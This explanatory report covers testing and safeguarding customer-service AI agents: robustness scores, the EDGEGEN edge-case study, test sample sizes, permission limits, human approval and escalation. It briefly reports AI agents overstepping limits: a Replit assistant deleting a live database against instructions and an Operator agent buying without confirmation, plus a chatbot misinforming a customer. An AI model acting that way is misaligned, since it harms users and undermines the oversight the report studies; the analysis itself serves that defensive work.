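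The overall score probably makes progress look slower than it would seem to customers. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so they had little room to improve. The consistency score also drops when an agent takes different steps or uses a different amount of computing, even if it reaches the right result every time. An auditor would care about that variation more than a customer who just wants a refund. The low score for consistency of outcomes is more worrying, because it reflects variation in the results themselves.

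### Training agents on invented edge cases

If agents fail on exceptions because they have seen few of them, developers can try to supply more. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates such cases from a company's policy. A language model extracts the rules and picks the five most important. The system then combines these rules, finds database records that fit each combination, and writes a customer request that challenges the rules. In one example, the customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie. The agent should check the customer's identity and then refuse, because the shop exchanges items only for another version of the same product.

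The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, generated 15 tasks for each of three test sets. GPT-5.4 attempted each task eight times, and the researchers trained six smaller models on the attempts that an automatic judge marked as fully successful. The table shows results for four of these models on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The score is the average progress an agent made towards meeting a task's requirements, where 1 means it met all of them in every run.

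| Model | Before training | Trained on the benchmark's own examples | Trained on generated edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The headline gain of 42%, calculated before rounding, is the weakest model's rise from 0.26 to 0.37. The largest model gained 0.01. With only 10 airline test scenarios, one scenario could change a score by up to 0.1, so most of these differences could be chance. Scores rose in all 18 combinations of model and test set, which is more persuasive evidence.

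Abichandani and colleagues also used the generated cases to improve an agent's prompt and tool descriptions without training the model. Gemma's score rose from 0.43 to 0.56 with the generated cases and to 0.51 with human-written ones. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.71 to 0.80 with the generated cases and to 0.83 with human-written ones. The method therefore seems most useful for small models and for companies without good examples of their own.

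Harder training cases didn't always help. Training Qwen 2.5 3B on requests that challenged one rule raised its best-run score from 0.35 to 0.67, but training it on requests that challenged two rules at once lowered the score to 0.24. That drop may not be real, because there were so few test scenarios. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that this method teaches agents to handle rules that interact. The researchers report average and best runs but not pass^k, so we don't know whether the trained agents became more consistent.

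The system sometimes misread the policy. The airline allows each passenger some free bags, depending on membership and cabin class, and charges $50 for each extra one. The model that extracted the rules turned this into a ban on exceeding the free allowance. A test based on that rule would fail an agent for correctly selling an extra bag, and training on it could teach the agent to refuse. Checking the test against the database wouldn't catch the error, because the customer, booking and bags could all be real records. For the airline policy, 10% of the extracted rules were wrong, and the model missed about an eighth of the rules that people found.

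The automatic grading had similar problems. People reviewed 10 airline runs that it had marked as fully successful and found only 6 clearly correct. In the other 4, the requirements were too loose, the task left out necessary details or the judge made a mistake. The same kind of grading was used to select the training examples, so some of them probably contained errors too.

### How many test runs are enough

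Suppose a company wants to show that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. The company therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support its claim with 95% confidence, or about 4,700 if one run fails. By the same calculation, eight successes in eight runs show only that the failure rate on that task is probably below 31%.

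The runs must also be independent samples of what customers will ask. A tester could reach 3,000 by running 50 tasks 60 times each, but that would cover only 50 situations. If an agent always fails on 1% of all situations, a random set of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them. The agent would then pass all 3,000 runs even though its true failure rate is ten times the limit.

Rare exceptions need their own tests. If 1 request in 100 falls under an exception, 3,000 randomly chosen requests will include about 30 exceptions. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, that supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than about 1 exception in 10. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, a method from engineering in which testers concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause failure. This finds faults sooner, but the failure rate on hard cases isn't the rate customers will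 experience. To estimate that rate, a company must also know how common each kind of case is.

The tests are also limited by their use of simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how people and language models differed when playing the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a version of the test that tries to cover more kinds of customer by giving them different personalities. Neither approach can guarantee that the test includes the unusual requests real customers will make.

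Finally, the evidence applies only to the system the company tested. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, policy or tools change. For example, an airline that raises its baggage fee needs to repeat the baggage tests. The spacecraft results also showed that scores can change for a model with the same name.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Few companies will run enough tests to show that failures are very rare, so they also need ways to limit the harm failures do. The strongest safeguard is to make some mistakes impossible. In τ-bench, the exchange tool returns an error if an order hasn't been delivered, so an agent can't break that rule even if it misreads the policy. Other rules depend on the agent to follow them. For example, the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

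Written instructions can't replace such limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit, whose AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An assistant without permission to delete the database couldn't have done so. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and having a separate program check each action before it takes effect. The reasoning is sound, but it comes from general engineering practice. Their case studies concern self-driving cars, a classifier and errors in machine perception, so they don't measure how many mistakes these limits prevent in customer service.

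Such a check will repeat any mistake in its rules, such as a misread baggage rule, every time it runs, as would the rule engines discussed earlier. It also restricts only what the agent does, so it can't stop the agent from giving customers false information. Air Canada's chatbot harmed a customer that way, and limiting its access to bookings would not have prevented it.

### Approval by a person

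A company can require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this kind of review explains why programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful if someone checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does. Wide adoption shows that people find the arrangement worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch.

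τ-bench's policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. This protects against misunderstandings about what the customer wants, but not against misunderstandings of the policy, because customers rarely know it. In the failed exchange described earlier, the simulated customer agreed to exchange one item without knowing that this would rule out exchanging the second. An agent may also skip the confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. The software around the agent should therefore enforce approval instead of leaving it to the prompt.

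Employees know more about the policy, but they also miss things. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chatbot's answer and asked an employee how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it after the trip. Even the tribunal's careful written decision contains two C$10 errors in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. A reviewer who approves hundreds of correct refunds a day will probably check each one less carefully than the tribunal checked its decision, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

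### Handing over difficult cases

An agent can also pass a conversation to a person when it is unsure. This takes less work than having someone approve every action, but it works only if the agent is less confident when it is about to fail. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which 20% of cases to hand over.

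Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability separately. They paired successful runs with failed ones and checked how often the agent had been more confident in the successful run. Recent models generally did better than older ones on the airline tasks but showed no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Escalation therefore looks more promising for structured customer service than for open-ended work.

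However, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was after it had finished each task. By then, a customer-service agent may already have cancelled the booking. A company would need to measure confidence before the agent acts, and the study doesn't show whether agents can judge their chances of success equally well at that point.

τ-bench's scoring also discourages escalation. The agent can transfer the customer to a person, but if the correct outcome is a refund, transferring the customer without issuing it scores zero, the same as refunding the wrong amount. Most factual tests likewise score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues would count a handover as a success when the agent has recognised that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. A test could give partial credit for such handovers and penalise wrong changes to the database, just as Kalai and colleagues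 propose penalising wrong answers.
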